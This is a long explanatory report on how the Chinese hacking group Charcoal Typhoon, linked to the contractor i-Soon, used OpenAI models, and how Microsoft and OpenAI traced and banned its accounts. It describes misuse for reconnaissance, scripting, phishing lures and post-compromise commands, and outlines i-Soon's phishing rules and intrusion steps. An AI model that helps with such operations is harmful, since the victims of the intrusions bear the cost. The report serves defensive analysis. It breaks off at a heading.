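# Charcoal Typhoon's use of OpenAI models and the February 2024 disclosure

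## Who is Charcoal Typhoon, and what could it do without AI?

Charcoal Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-affiliated hacking group. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that they had cut off the group's access to OpenAI's large language models, along with that of four other groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as GPT-4, that produces text and computer code in response to written requests. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), Charcoal Typhoon used the models to research companies and security tools, debug code, write scripts (short programs that automate a task), and produce text that it probably wanted for phishing. OpenAI thought its models added little to what such users could already do.

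Security researchers call Charcoal Typhoon a threat actor, meaning a person or group they track for hostile activity on computer networks. Microsoft said in the February announcement that it was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of which it classed as nation-state actors. It said Charcoal Typhoon usually targeted government, higher education, communications infrastructure, oil and gas, and information technology, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. Microsoft had also seen the group take an interest in institutions and individuals around the world who oppose China's policies. This interest suggests that the group works for a government, since dissidents have few trade secrets to steal.

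### One group, many names

Microsoft used to call the group CHROMIUM, and Recorded Future calls it RedHotel. Recorded Future's *RedHotel* (2023) also lists the names Aquatic Panda (CrowdStrike), BRONZE UNIVERSITY (Secureworks), Earth Lusca (Trend Micro) and Red Scylla (PwC).

Each security company sees only the break-ins at its own customers or the traffic that its own sensors pick up. It groups incidents that seem to have the same people behind them, based on the malicious software, the choice of victims and the infrastructure, meaning the servers, domains, internet addresses and accounts from which a group operates. Companies with different evidence draw the boundaries of a group in different places. So Microsoft wrote only that Charcoal Typhoon "overlaps with" Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel and BRONZE UNIVERSITY, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same group. An incident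 that CrowdStrike blames on Aquatic Panda is probably Charcoal Typhoon's work, but it may not be.

This group was harder to identify than most because it uses ShadowPad and Winnti, two families of malware that many Chinese groups share privately. Finding either one on a victim's computer is therefore weak evidence of who put it there. Recorded Future tracked the group under a provisional label, TAG-22, before naming it RedHotel. Another firm, Symantec, had attributed some overlapping activity to a different Chinese group, Budworm, but Recorded Future attributed it to RedHotel because the servers, tools and victims were a better match.

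CrowdStrike's *OverWatch Exposes AQUATIC PANDA in Possession of Log4Shell Exploit Tools* (2021) describes an intrusion by the group at a large academic institution in December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT came out. On 9 December the public learned of a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging component that many programs use. Four days later someone put working attack code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. CrowdStrike thinks the intruders probably used a modified version of the Log4j attack to get into a vulnerable server.

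Their first moves were clumsy. They ran a series of Linux commands on a machine that ran Windows, and the commands failed. After that they did better:

- They checked what privileges they had on the machine and looked for a way to stop its security software.
- They fetched more scripts and three disguised files from a remote server, which unpacked into what was probably a reverse shell, a program that lets an outsider control the machine.
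- They tried several times to copy the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, in order to extract passwords, and compressed the copy so that they could take it away.
- They deleted their programs from two folders to cover their tracks.

CrowdStrike monitored the intrusion and kept the institution informed, and the institution patched the server and shut the intruders out. CrowdStrike later linked the case to Aquatic Panda through the remote infrastructure. The group had broken in less than three weeks after the flaw was announced, and it may have got the essential code for free.

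The group could also work on a large scale. Recorded Future found probable victims in 17 countries and territories between 2021 and 2023. In 2022 and 2023, it tracked more than 100 internet addresses from which the group controlled its malware. In late 2022, the group signed a malicious file with a certificate stolen from a Taiwanese gaming company to make it look legitimate. It directed the malware's traffic to a server that probably belonged to a Vietnamese government institute.

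### The link to i-Soon

On 16 February, two days after the disclosure, an anonymous user posted more than 500 internal documents from the Chinese company Anxun Information Technology, better known as i-Soon, on GitHub. (The Internet Archive saved a copy of the page on the 17th, though some accounts date the leak to the 18th.) The leak was probably not a reaction to the disclosure. Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne told Krebs on Security, a news site on computer crime, that the email account behind the GitHub profile dated from 15 January. Mei Danowski, a former intelligence analyst who writes about the Chinese industry, suspected a disgruntled employee.

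In the leaked chats, Krebs on Security found staff complaining about long hours and low pay, and the founders worrying about weakening sales. One employee told his boss that they had just hacked a university on their latest list, then learned that the client had never asked for it.

Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) compared the leaked files with the company's earlier records of RedHotel. The files mention data that i-Soon took from Nepal Telecom in May 2021, the same month Recorded Future saw data flowing from Nepal Telecom to a RedHotel server. The files also list several Hong Kong universities as victims between 2019 and 2021, and attackers had used server names containing abbreviations of two of them. i-Soon and RedHotel also shared domains, malware and a base in Chengdu, where 122 of i-Soon's 159 employees worked. Any one of these overlaps could be a coincidence, but together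 they are strong evidence linking i-Soon to RedHotel. ESET (2025), a Slovak security company that calls the group FishMonger, later said it had independently confirmed that i-Soon runs it.

i-Soon is larger than Charcoal Typhoon, though. Recorded Future concluded that the firm probably had at least three teams: RedHotel for breaking into networks, RedAlpha for stealing passwords through large-scale phishing, and Poison Carp for attacking mobile phones. Charcoal Typhoon corresponds to RedHotel, so people Microsoft would not call Charcoal Typhoon probably did some of i-Soon's work.

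The FBI's public notice *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025), released on 5 March, lists Charcoal Typhoon and Chromium among the names under which researchers track i-Soon's activities. The list also includes Red Alpha, so it covers the company as a whole. On the same day, a federal court in New York unsealed an indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry.

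Two security companies and the FBI tie the group to i-Soon, so it is reasonable to infer that people at the firm were using the accounts that OpenAI closed. But nobody has published evidence that connects a particular account to a particular employee, and neither the FBI's document nor the prosecutors' mentions OpenAI.

The charges are also untested. The ten defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* says every fact in the indictment should be treated as an allegation. China had already rejected the accusations made in February 2024, when Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its US embassy, said it opposed "groundless smears and accusations against China", according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft says hackers from China, Russia, North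 Korea and Iran*.

### What i-Soon could do by 2023

With that caution, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* is the fullest account of the firm's methods, covering about 2016 to 2023. i-Soon's main customers were the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and it dealt with at least 43 of their bureaus. Sometimes a bureau named the target, and sometimes i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards. It charged the equivalent of roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox, and extra to analyse the contents. In 2021 it took in tens of millions of dollars.

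One way into an inbox was spear phishing, which means sending a particular person a deceptive message written to get their password or put malicious software on their computer. i-Soon gave its staff a list of rules for this. The first was "No batch sending", repeated three times, because identical messages are easier to detect. The second was to leave the link out of the first email and send it only after some conversation. The seventh repeated this: "Must chat with the target first before giving the link." This work is slow and requires a fair command of the victim's language, which an LLM could obviously help with.

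Much of the rest was already automated. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, i-Soon sold an "Automated Penetration Testing Platform" that it advertised as able to send phishing emails, create files containing malware and clone websites to collect personal information. It also sold a "Divine Mathematician Password Cracking Platform". Its Outlook tool generated a phishing link and downloaded the mailbox of anyone who clicked on it. The tool could sometimes bypass multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A Twitter tool could take over an account and post from it. i-Soon also boasted of an "arsenal" of zero-days, flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them, but this was a sales claim, and prosecutors did not say how large the arsenal was.

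The results were uneven, and the two best-known attempts on the US government failed. In October 2017, prosecutors allege, i-Soon employees sent spear-phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with a link to a copy of the agency's sign-in page, but gained no access. This looks like the batch sending that the first rule forbids, but the U.S. Department of Justice gave no date for the rules, and i-Soon may have written them later. In May 2018 Liang Guodong, one of the defendants, tried the same method on about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its International Trade Administration, and multi-factor authentication helped to stop him. His failure is weaker evidence about the firm because the indictment describes him as a former i-Soon employee by then, and Recorded Future connects him mainly with RedAlpha, the phishing team.

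i-Soon had more success against less well-defended targets. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that in 2017 it broke into a New York newspaper critical of the Communist Party, and later sold the police a spreadsheet of internet addresses inside China that had visited the newspaper's website, to help them find dissidents. In early 2020 it got into at least 21 user accounts at an American state university. In 2022 and 2023 it compromised, for the second time, an email server at a large American religious organisation that had sent missionaries to China, and gained access to about 200 email addresses of executives and staff. Its chief operating officer, Chen Cheng, also offered to sell inboxes at the foreign ministries of Taiwan and India, which came from an outside associate.

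Some evidence from outside the case supports the prosecutors' allegation that i-Soon broke into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly in July 2022. In August 2023, long before the indictment became public, Recorded Future reported that RedHotel had probably compromised a US state legislature in July 2022. It did not name the legislature, but the month and the kind of victim match. ESET also reported that the group attacked seven organisations in 2022, including government bodies in Taiwan and Thailand, Catholic charities in Hungary and the United States, and a think tank in France. In most of those cases, the intruders seemed to have administrator-level access to the network already.

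i-Soon was a capable contractor with some sloppy habits. By the time OpenAI's models became useful, it already had its own phishing software, access to malware that it shared with other Chinese groups, and paying customers.

### Sanctions and later sightings

Britain froze i-Soon's assets on 9 December 2025. The UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025) accuses the firm of targeting more than 80 government and private computer systems around the world. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025), which gives the formal reasons, says the firm gained access to more than 80 foreign government and business networks and exploited previously unknown flaws. Beijing called the sanctions "political manipulation", according to Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber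 firms* (2025).

The European Union followed with sanctions on 16 March 2026, also listing i-Soon's co-founders, Chen Cheng and chief executive Wu Haibo. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026) accuses i-Soon of targeting critical infrastructure in member states and selling classified information. This time China called the sanctions "unlawful", according to Free Malaysia Today's *China calls latest EU cyber sanctions ‘unlawful’* (2026). Neither Britain nor the EU mentioned AI in its reasons for the sanctions.

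The firm kept operating after it lost the OpenAI accounts and, within days, its internal files. Recorded Future saw RedAlpha register a new phishing domain on 27 February 2024, and on 2 March several addresses under a known RedHotel domain began pointing to a new server. ESET's *China-aligned FishMonger updates its arsenal, targets governments in Asia and Latin America* (June 2026), the most recent report on the group, describes two Windows versions of SprySOCKS, a backdoor previously known only on Linux. One of them can hide its own files and network connections. The victims were mostly government organisations in Honduras, Taiwan, Thailand and Pakistan. But the attacks ESET recorded were in 2023 and 2024, so the report is not evidence that the group is still active in 2026.

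## What did the group use OpenAI's models for?

Nearly everything publicly known about how Charcoal Typhoon used the models comes from two short passages in the February 2024 announcements. OpenAI described the group's use in one sentence, while Microsoft published a short profile of the group and four categories of use, with a line on each. The companies had shared information before publishing, so their agreement on a point is not independent confirmation of it.

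| Kind of use | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Companies and cybersecurity tools | Technologies, platforms and vulnerabilities; widely available security tools |
| Code | Debugging code and generating scripts | Generating and refining scripts; developing tools |
| Text | Content probably meant for phishing | Translation and communication, probably to make contact with targets or manipulate them |
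| Commands | Not mentioned | Commands, deeper access and control of the kind an intruder wants once inside a system |

OpenAI's and Microsoft's accounts differ little on research, code and text. Only OpenAI mentions companies, which could mean the group was looking into possible victims. Vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker can exploit, appear only in Microsoft's account. OpenAI lists translation among the five groups' general uses but not in its sentence on Charcoal Typhoon. The difference over commands matters more, because they are the only use that suggests work inside a victim's system.

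### Research, scripts and messages

Attackers do what Microsoft calls "LLM-informed reconnaissance" before a break-in, when they choose a victim and find out what software it runs. Neither company published any of the group's prompts, so the examples here are guesses. An attacker doing reconnaissance might ask which remote login programs universities commonly use, and then whether researchers have reported flaws in one of them. Someone learning to use a network scanner might ask what its settings do.

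Microsoft described the security tools as "commodity" ones, meaning that anyone can buy or download them. The group had used such tools for years. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which includes a page on the group under one of its other names. That page, *Earth Lusca* (2022), lists Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows. It is unknown whether the group asked OpenAI's models about either of them.

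Attackers can use scripts at any stage of an intrusion. According to MITRE, Earth Lusca used Python scripts to check which services a machine exposed to the network and to build reverse shells. It used another script to extract a record of remote connections from the Windows logs. A user might share a script that crashes halfway through a list of internet addresses and ask why. Nothing in this ordinary request would show whether the addresses belonged to the user's employer or to a victim.

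OpenAI's word "debug" implies that the group brought some code of its own. Neither company called that code malware. If the users worked at i-Soon, as seems likely, some of the code may have come from the software the firm sold to the police, but that is speculation.

Social engineering means manipulating people instead of machines, most commonly through phishing. It usually comes at the start of an intrusion, when the attacker needs a password or a click. The group's usual targets were in places where people speak Thai, Mongolian, Malay, French and Nepali, among other languages. A typical request might be to translate into good French a polite email asking a researcher for a copy of a conference paper. Such an email would contain nothing harmful, and it would fit i-Soon's rule about chatting with the target before sending a link. OpenAI wrote that the content was "likely for use in phishing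 campaigns", and Microsoft wrote that it "could be used" on targets, but neither said that the group had sent any of it.

There is also some doubt about whether the group used the models for translation. Microsoft's line about this appears word for word in two places in the same post, the profile of Charcoal Typhoon and an appendix that defines the category in general. If Microsoft wrote the definition first and pasted it into the profile, the line is poor evidence of what this particular group did. But Microsoft could easily have written the profile first and copied the line into the appendix. The appendix's definition of scripting repeats a phrase about identifying "certain user events on a system" from the profile of the North Korean group Emerald Sleet, so Microsoft seems to have drawn at least some of its definitions from the profiles.

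### Commands inside a victim's system

Microsoft called the remaining category "LLM-refined operational command techniques". It wrote that Charcoal Typhoon used LLMs for "advanced commands, deeper system access, and control representative of post-compromise behavior", but gave no example. Post-compromise behavior is what an intruder does after getting in, such as exploring the system or gaining wider access to it.

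Much of this activity uses commands that come with the operating system. The Earth Lusca page records the group using "whoami", "ipconfig" and "tasklist", which system administrators use every day to see the current user, the network settings and the running programs. MITRE's *Aquatic Panda* (2022), a separate page on an overlapping group, describes some more advanced steps. The intruders copied the Windows security log and changed a setting so that they could log in to other machines with a password's hash, a scrambled form of the password, without knowing the password.

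A request for this kind of help might simply ask how to list every account with administrator rights on a Windows server. In 2021, the group ran Linux commands that failed, and a chatbot could have corrected them in seconds.

Microsoft's wording doesn't establish the most serious reading, that members of the group consulted an OpenAI model while they were inside someone's network. "Representative of" describes the kind of command, and a person practising on a test machine or writing instructions for colleagues would ask for the same ones. Microsoft's summary of the group's use, just above the four categories, lists tool development, scripting, security tools and content for social engineering, but not commands, and OpenAI didn't mention commands at all.

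Microsoft applied the same label to Salmon Typhoon, the other Chinese group in the disclosure, where it covered "an interest in specific file types and concealment tactics within operating systems". OpenAI described what is probably the same activity as research into common ways of hiding processes on a system, so the label can cover simply asking questions. Charcoal Typhoon may have used a model during a live intrusion, but the published evidence is one phrase that fits several other explanations.

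### More detail on the other four groups

Microsoft was more specific about other groups. It said that Emerald Sleet had asked about Follina, a publicly known flaw in a Windows support tool, and had looked for think tanks and experts focused on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm had a model write phishing emails, including one posing as a message from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also sought help disabling antivirus software. Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, questions that Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine.

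These details help explain why the groups used the models. The lure for feminists shows who the intended victims were, and the questions about radar suggest what a military customer wanted to know. Charcoal Typhoon's profile doesn't name a security flaw, describe an email or identify a subject of research more specific than "various companies". Without the group's name and the list of its usual targets, the account of its AI use could describe almost any hacking group.

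Salmon Typhoon's profile contains the only refusal in the disclosure. The group asked for help with code that Microsoft thought might be malicious, and the model declined. Neither account of Charcoal Typhoon includes a refusal. Perhaps its requests looked too ordinary to refuse, or a model refused some of them and the companies chose not to report it. Microsoft described the profiles as "a sample of observed activity", picked to illustrate techniques that the security industry should track, so the omission is weak evidence for either explanation.

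In a Reuters report, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*, Satter (2024) quoted Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, as saying of the groups, "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user". That description fits Charcoal Typhoon better than Crimson Sandstorm, which asked how to disable antivirus software, something most users don't do.

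Some news coverage did not distinguish between the two Chinese groups. Satter wrote that Chinese state-backed hackers had asked about rival intelligence agencies and "notable individuals", but Microsoft's post attributed those questions to Salmon Typhoon. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* (2024) gave a single list of uses for both groups: reconnaissance, finding coding errors and improving operational commands. That list omits the phishing content that OpenAI and Microsoft had both reported for Charcoal Typhoon.

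### What the companies withheld

The two posts leave out:

- how many accounts the group had
- how much it used them
- when it used them
- which versions of the models it used
- what it asked and what the models answered
- whether any of the output played a part in an attack, and on whom.

Satter asked how much activity there had been and how many accounts had been suspended across all five groups. Neither Burt nor Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, would say.

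Without those figures, the description could fit one employee who tried ChatGPT for a week or a team that relied on it for a year. On timing, Microsoft said only that it saw the activity "in recent operations". For Salmon Typhoon, it gave a period, "throughout 2023".

The model version matters because GPT-4 was much better at writing code than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI was offering for free at the time. OpenAI's post mentions GPT-4 only in connection with earlier tests of how far it could help an attacker. Without the prompts, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the group was asking beginners' or experts' questions.

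The February 2024 disclosure named five groups but included little about their methods. Later disclosures have included more about methods and less about who the actors were. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewed summaries of activity on accounts that had misused the models and matched 13,873 actions to 482 techniques in MITRE's catalogue. It anonymised the data so that readers could not identify the actors.

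### What MITRE did with Microsoft's categories

Microsoft said it was working with MITRE to add its categories to one of two public catalogues, either ATT&CK or ATLAS. ATT&CK covers attackers' techniques in general and includes the pages on Earth Lusca and Aquatic Panda, while ATLAS covers threats involving AI. Security teams use these catalogues as a common vocabulary, so that different companies can report the same behaviour under the same heading.

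The list that Microsoft published for MITRE, in an appendix to its post, has nine categories and is supposed to be complete. It leaves out two that Microsoft had just used in the profiles. One is operational commands, the most worrying item in Charcoal Typhoon's profile, and the other is technical translation, which Microsoft attributed to Salmon Typhoon. The list also adds four categories that appear in none of the profiles, including the use of LLMs to get around security features such as two-factor authentication. Microsoft did not explain the omissions or the additions.

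MITRE accepted the general idea but not the list, adding just one entry on the subject, "Artificial Intelligence", in version 15 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2024) dates to 23 April 2024. Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a security firm's copy of the entry, shows that the entry was created on 11 March, less than four weeks after the disclosure, and cites both companies' posts.

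The entry is about obtaining AI tools, and MITRE filed it alongside entries on obtaining malware and other software. MITRE's examples of how attackers use the tools include reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering and the development of payloads, the malicious code that an attack delivers. These examples cover three of the four uses that Microsoft attributed to Charcoal Typhoon, but not the fourth, commands inside a victim's system.

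Two years later, MITRE divided these uses into narrower categories, two of which it created on 25 March 2026. *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers attackers who use LLMs to research their targets, which is close to Microsoft's reconnaissance category. *Generate Content* (2026) covers phishing lures and AI translation but excludes malicious scripts, which MITRE classifies under developing capabilities. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added more techniques involving AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

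The closest match for the operational commands is *Generate Malicious Commands*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS about attackers who use an LLM to turn ordinary language into commands. Its example is APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, which used a model hosted on Hugging Face in a campaign with malware called LAMEHUG. Generating commands as part of a malware campaign goes well beyond anything Microsoft or OpenAI reported about Charcoal Typhoon.

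MITRE has not added AI use to its records of the group itself. It last revised the Earth Lusca page in June 2025 and the Aquatic Panda page on 31 July 2026. Each lists dozens of techniques, and none of them involves AI. However, MITRE's entry on querying AI services gives Emerald Sleet, under its other name, Kimsuky, as an example of a group that used LLMs to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts. That closely follows what Microsoft wrote in February 2024. MITRE has not explained why it treated the two groups differently, but Microsoft's profile of Charcoal Typhoon contains nothing as concrete.

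## How was the group found and cut off?

By its own account, Microsoft discovered Charcoal Typhoon's use of AI by watching infrastructure that it already knew the group used. In one sentence of the February 2024 post, Microsoft wrote that the activities it described came from "known threat actor infrastructure" and that it had then shared them with OpenAI. Spelled out, the process had four steps:

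1. Microsoft's analysts and automated systems tracked the group's infrastructure and the online identities it used.
2. They saw activity there that involved LLMs.
3. Microsoft gave OpenAI the information.
4. OpenAI looked for matching use of its own platform and closed the accounts it connected with the group.

Neither company said what the information was. It may have been a list of internet addresses, which OpenAI could compare with the addresses its users logged in from. But an address alone is weak evidence. For example, the group's malware connected to a server in Vietnam, and someone who used ChatGPT from that server might have worked at the institute that probably owned it. OpenAI presumably also checked what the accounts were doing before it blamed the group.

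Microsoft said that "all associated accounts and assets" had been closed but did not specify what the assets were. OpenAI referred more cautiously to "the identified OpenAI accounts". Neither company gave a date for the closures, so it is unclear how long the group kept its access after Microsoft first noticed it.

### What the method catches and misses

Investigators who start from a known group's servers can find users whose requests look harmless, as most of Charcoal Typhoon's probably did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) puts a "meaningful share" of hostile activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or not depending on the context. Knowing that a request came from a hacking group's server supplies some of that context.

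The method misses groups that nobody tracks, and known groups working from somewhere nobody has linked to them. If Microsoft searched only from Charcoal Typhoon's servers, it could have overlooked people in i-Soon's separate phishing team who were using ChatGPT for the same employer. The disclosure is also a poor guide to how many hackers were using OpenAI's models in 2023, because it could only include groups that Microsoft already knew.

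OpenAI has since used similar evidence in other cases. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes accounts that used infrastructure related to two other Chinese hacking groups. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI connected Chinese-language accounts with known phishing campaigns, partly because one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. The same report also describes Korean-language accounts that resembled a North Korean operation previously described by the security firm Trellix, but OpenAI said it could not confirm who was behind them. The February 2024 posts named all five groups without this kind of explanation, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the match was for Charcoal Typhoon.

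### A ban based on who the user is

On the same day, Microsoft published four principles for dealing with state hackers, state-backed manipulation campaigns and cybercrime syndicates that use AI:

- When it identifies one of these groups using its own AI services, it will disrupt the group's activities, for example by disabling accounts or limiting access to resources.
- When it sees one using another company's AI, it will promptly notify that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can check the findings and act under its own policies.
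- It will regularly exchange information with other organisations about how such groups use AI.
- It will tell the public what it has found and done, "as appropriate".

The second principle fits Charcoal Typhoon, whose accounts were with OpenAI. OpenAI made similar commitments in its own post, including one to keep informing the public "when warranted". Both companies qualified their commitments, so neither promised to report every case.

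Tom Burt, the Microsoft vice president, told Satter that the ban applied whether or not a group had broken the law or the terms of service. He said of the hackers Microsoft tracked, "we don't want them to have access to this technology". A rule against harmful requests would have covered little of the activity that the two companies reported from Charcoal Typhoon.

A ban on identified groups depends on identifying them correctly. Security companies disagree about the boundaries between this group and similar ones, and Microsoft's principles don't set a standard of proof or mention any way to appeal. This is a minor concern when the user is a state hacker, but it would be more serious if an innocent person were banned because they shared a server with one.

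Satter also wrote that the ban did not cover Microsoft products such as the Bing search engine. Burt defended the ban by calling AI "both new and incredibly powerful". But Microsoft wrote in its post that the hackers seemed to be using AI as "another productivity tool", and compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to the use of a search engine. Charcoal Typhoon could have used Bing for many of its own questions about companies and security tools. Burt's distinction makes more sense for code and phishing messages, because a search engine can find examples of these but doesn't write them to order.

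### Did the companies spy on their users?

Six days after the disclosure, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024) that the companies could have known how the group used their models only by spying on chatbot sessions. He assumed that the terms of service allowed this, though he said he hadn't read them. He was not surprised, but he thought the announcement confirmed that AI companies watch what their users do.

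Some of Schneier's readers objected. One compared the practice to an email provider scanning messages for spam. Another, signing as "bcs", pointed out that Microsoft might have detected the hackers by other means and only then noticed that they were using LLMs. On 22 February Schneier added a link to commentary on his use of the word "spying", but he didn't change the title or the argument.

Schneier returned to the subject in June in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, an essay he wrote with Barath Raghavan. They responded to the objection that it is unfair to call cloud companies' monitoring of their services spying, because everyone expects it. They drew on an idea from the marine scientist Daniel Pauly, who argued in 1995 that each generation of fisheries researchers had compared fish stocks with those at the start of their own careers. Each decline therefore looked modest, and the researchers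 failed to see how large the total decline was.

Schneier and Raghavan think the same has happened to privacy. People now expect companies to record what they do online because companies have done so for years. In the United States, the Supreme Court ties the right to privacy to what a person can reasonably expect, so if expectations keep falling, legal protection will too. Schneier and Raghavan want regulators to start from what a healthy system would look like instead of from current habits.

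That is a good answer to the reader who brought up spam filters, but it doesn't address bcs's point. If Microsoft's account is accurate, the search began with the hackers' servers, and nobody had to go through ordinary users' conversations to find the hackers. Schneier was wrong that spying on chats was the only way to learn that these groups were using the models.

His account of what happened next was better supported. A connection to ChatGPT is encrypted, so someone watching the network can see that a server contacted OpenAI but can't see what the user typed. Yet the companies knew that Charcoal Typhoon had asked for help with scripts and that Crimson Sandstorm had wanted an email to lure feminists, so someone, or some software, must have examined the content of those conversations. OpenAI confirmed this in its post, writing that its investigators study how hostile users behave on the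 platform and what they seem to want, partly with the help of its own models. Microsoft wrote that it had observed Salmon Typhoon's requests for possibly malicious code, but it did not say whether OpenAI had shown it the conversations.

Reading a suspected hacking group's chats is very different from reading everyone's, and the February 2024 posts don't show that OpenAI read everyone's. Later evidence suggests that its monitoring extends beyond suspects. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. To produce that estimate, it must have had some way to sort ordinary people's conversations by subject, although software could have done the sorting and a sample might have been enough. Whether this is spying depends mostly on what users ought to be able to expect, the question Schneier and Raghavan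 wanted to reopen.

### What closing accounts can achieve

OpenAI said in February 2024 that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse, but that it aimed to make it harder for malicious users to go unnoticed.

At least one of the five groups may have come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), published a year after the disclosure, describes newly banned accounts, some of which behaved like Emerald Sleet. OpenAI found them through a tip from an unnamed industry partner, much as it had found the original accounts. It called their link to North Korea only potential. A Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 also returned, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operation was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

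Models that run without an account are a harder problem. Developers such as Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released models that people can download and run on their own computers. The developer doesn't see those requests and has no account to close. In 2023, when Salmon Typhoon and probably Charcoal Typhoon were trying out OpenAI's models, the downloadable ones were much weaker, so losing access to OpenAI would have set a group back more than it would today.

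By 2025 OpenAI was finding users in China who worked with ChatGPT alongside other companies' models. One used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The code relied mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1, set up to run locally, and the same account referred to models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some users OpenAI linked to the Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda groups were setting up local models such as DeepSeek. The accounts connected with phishing campaigns asked ChatGPT what they could automate with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

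The clearest example involves propaganda rather than hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* says the group had probably used a different model to prepare. According to other reports from the same user, teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Alibaba models on their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The campaign seems to have failed. Most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement, and the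 related YouTube videos had only a handful of views.

A determined user who is refused or loses an account can go elsewhere, but may still lose something by switching. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more sets of users, probably in China, who turned to ChatGPT for propaganda even though OpenAI doesn't allow access from China and they could easily have used Chinese models. OpenAI said it didn't know why they had chosen an American model. Perhaps they thought it wrote better English, in which case closing their accounts took away something they valued.

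### Reporting becomes routine

Closing an account also stops OpenAI from seeing what the user does. If OpenAI had banned the user in the Takaichi case as soon as ChatGPT refused, it would not have seen the status report. Information gathered before a ban can be more useful than the ban itself. While investigating the suspected North Korean accounts, OpenAI found web addresses hosting malicious programs that security companies apparently didn't know about. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the programs. The February 2024 posts contained no addresses or files from Charcoal Typhoon that other defenders could look for.

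Bob Rotsted of OpenAI told Satter that the February 2024 disclosure was one of the first times, and perhaps the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how hackers used its technology. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scams and propaganda operations as well as hackers. Its reports by then followed a standard format, with separate headings for who the users were, how they behaved, what the models produced and what effect it had. OpenAI also still classified hackers' requests using Microsoft's categories, which MITRE had not adopted as a list.

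OpenAI has continued to publish these reports through 2026, including *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) on 25 August. Other companies publish similar reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, followed three reports in 2025 and covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Publishing these details helps the companies recognise each other's cases. In 2025, for example, OpenAI used details that Anthropic had published to link a propaganda operation on Anthropic's models to one that OpenAI had banned the year before.

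Each company still sees only what happens on its own service. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that when hackers divide their work among several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how the hackers are using any one model.

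## How much did the models help?

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and tried to judge it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Measuring uplift means comparing how the same actor does the same task with and without the model. Without ChatGPT, Charcoal Typhoon would still have had search engines, translation software, programmers and probably i-Soon's phishing tools, so the model's answers helped only where they were better or quicker than those.

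A model can help an actor do familiar work faster or do something it couldn't do before. As a hypothetical example of the first, suppose a campaign takes 100 days of labour, including 10 spent writing lures, the messages meant to make a victim click. A model that halves the writing time saves five days, or 5% of the labour. Even a model that wrote every lure instantly would save only 10%.

Counting the days saved would miss two other ways a model could help. If nobody in the group can write Mongolian well enough to fool a Mongolian official, and translation software can't either, a model that can would make a new campaign possible. A model could also improve the quality of the lures. If better lures fooled three people in every hundred instead of two, the group would get 50% more victims from the same number of messages.

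### What the companies concluded

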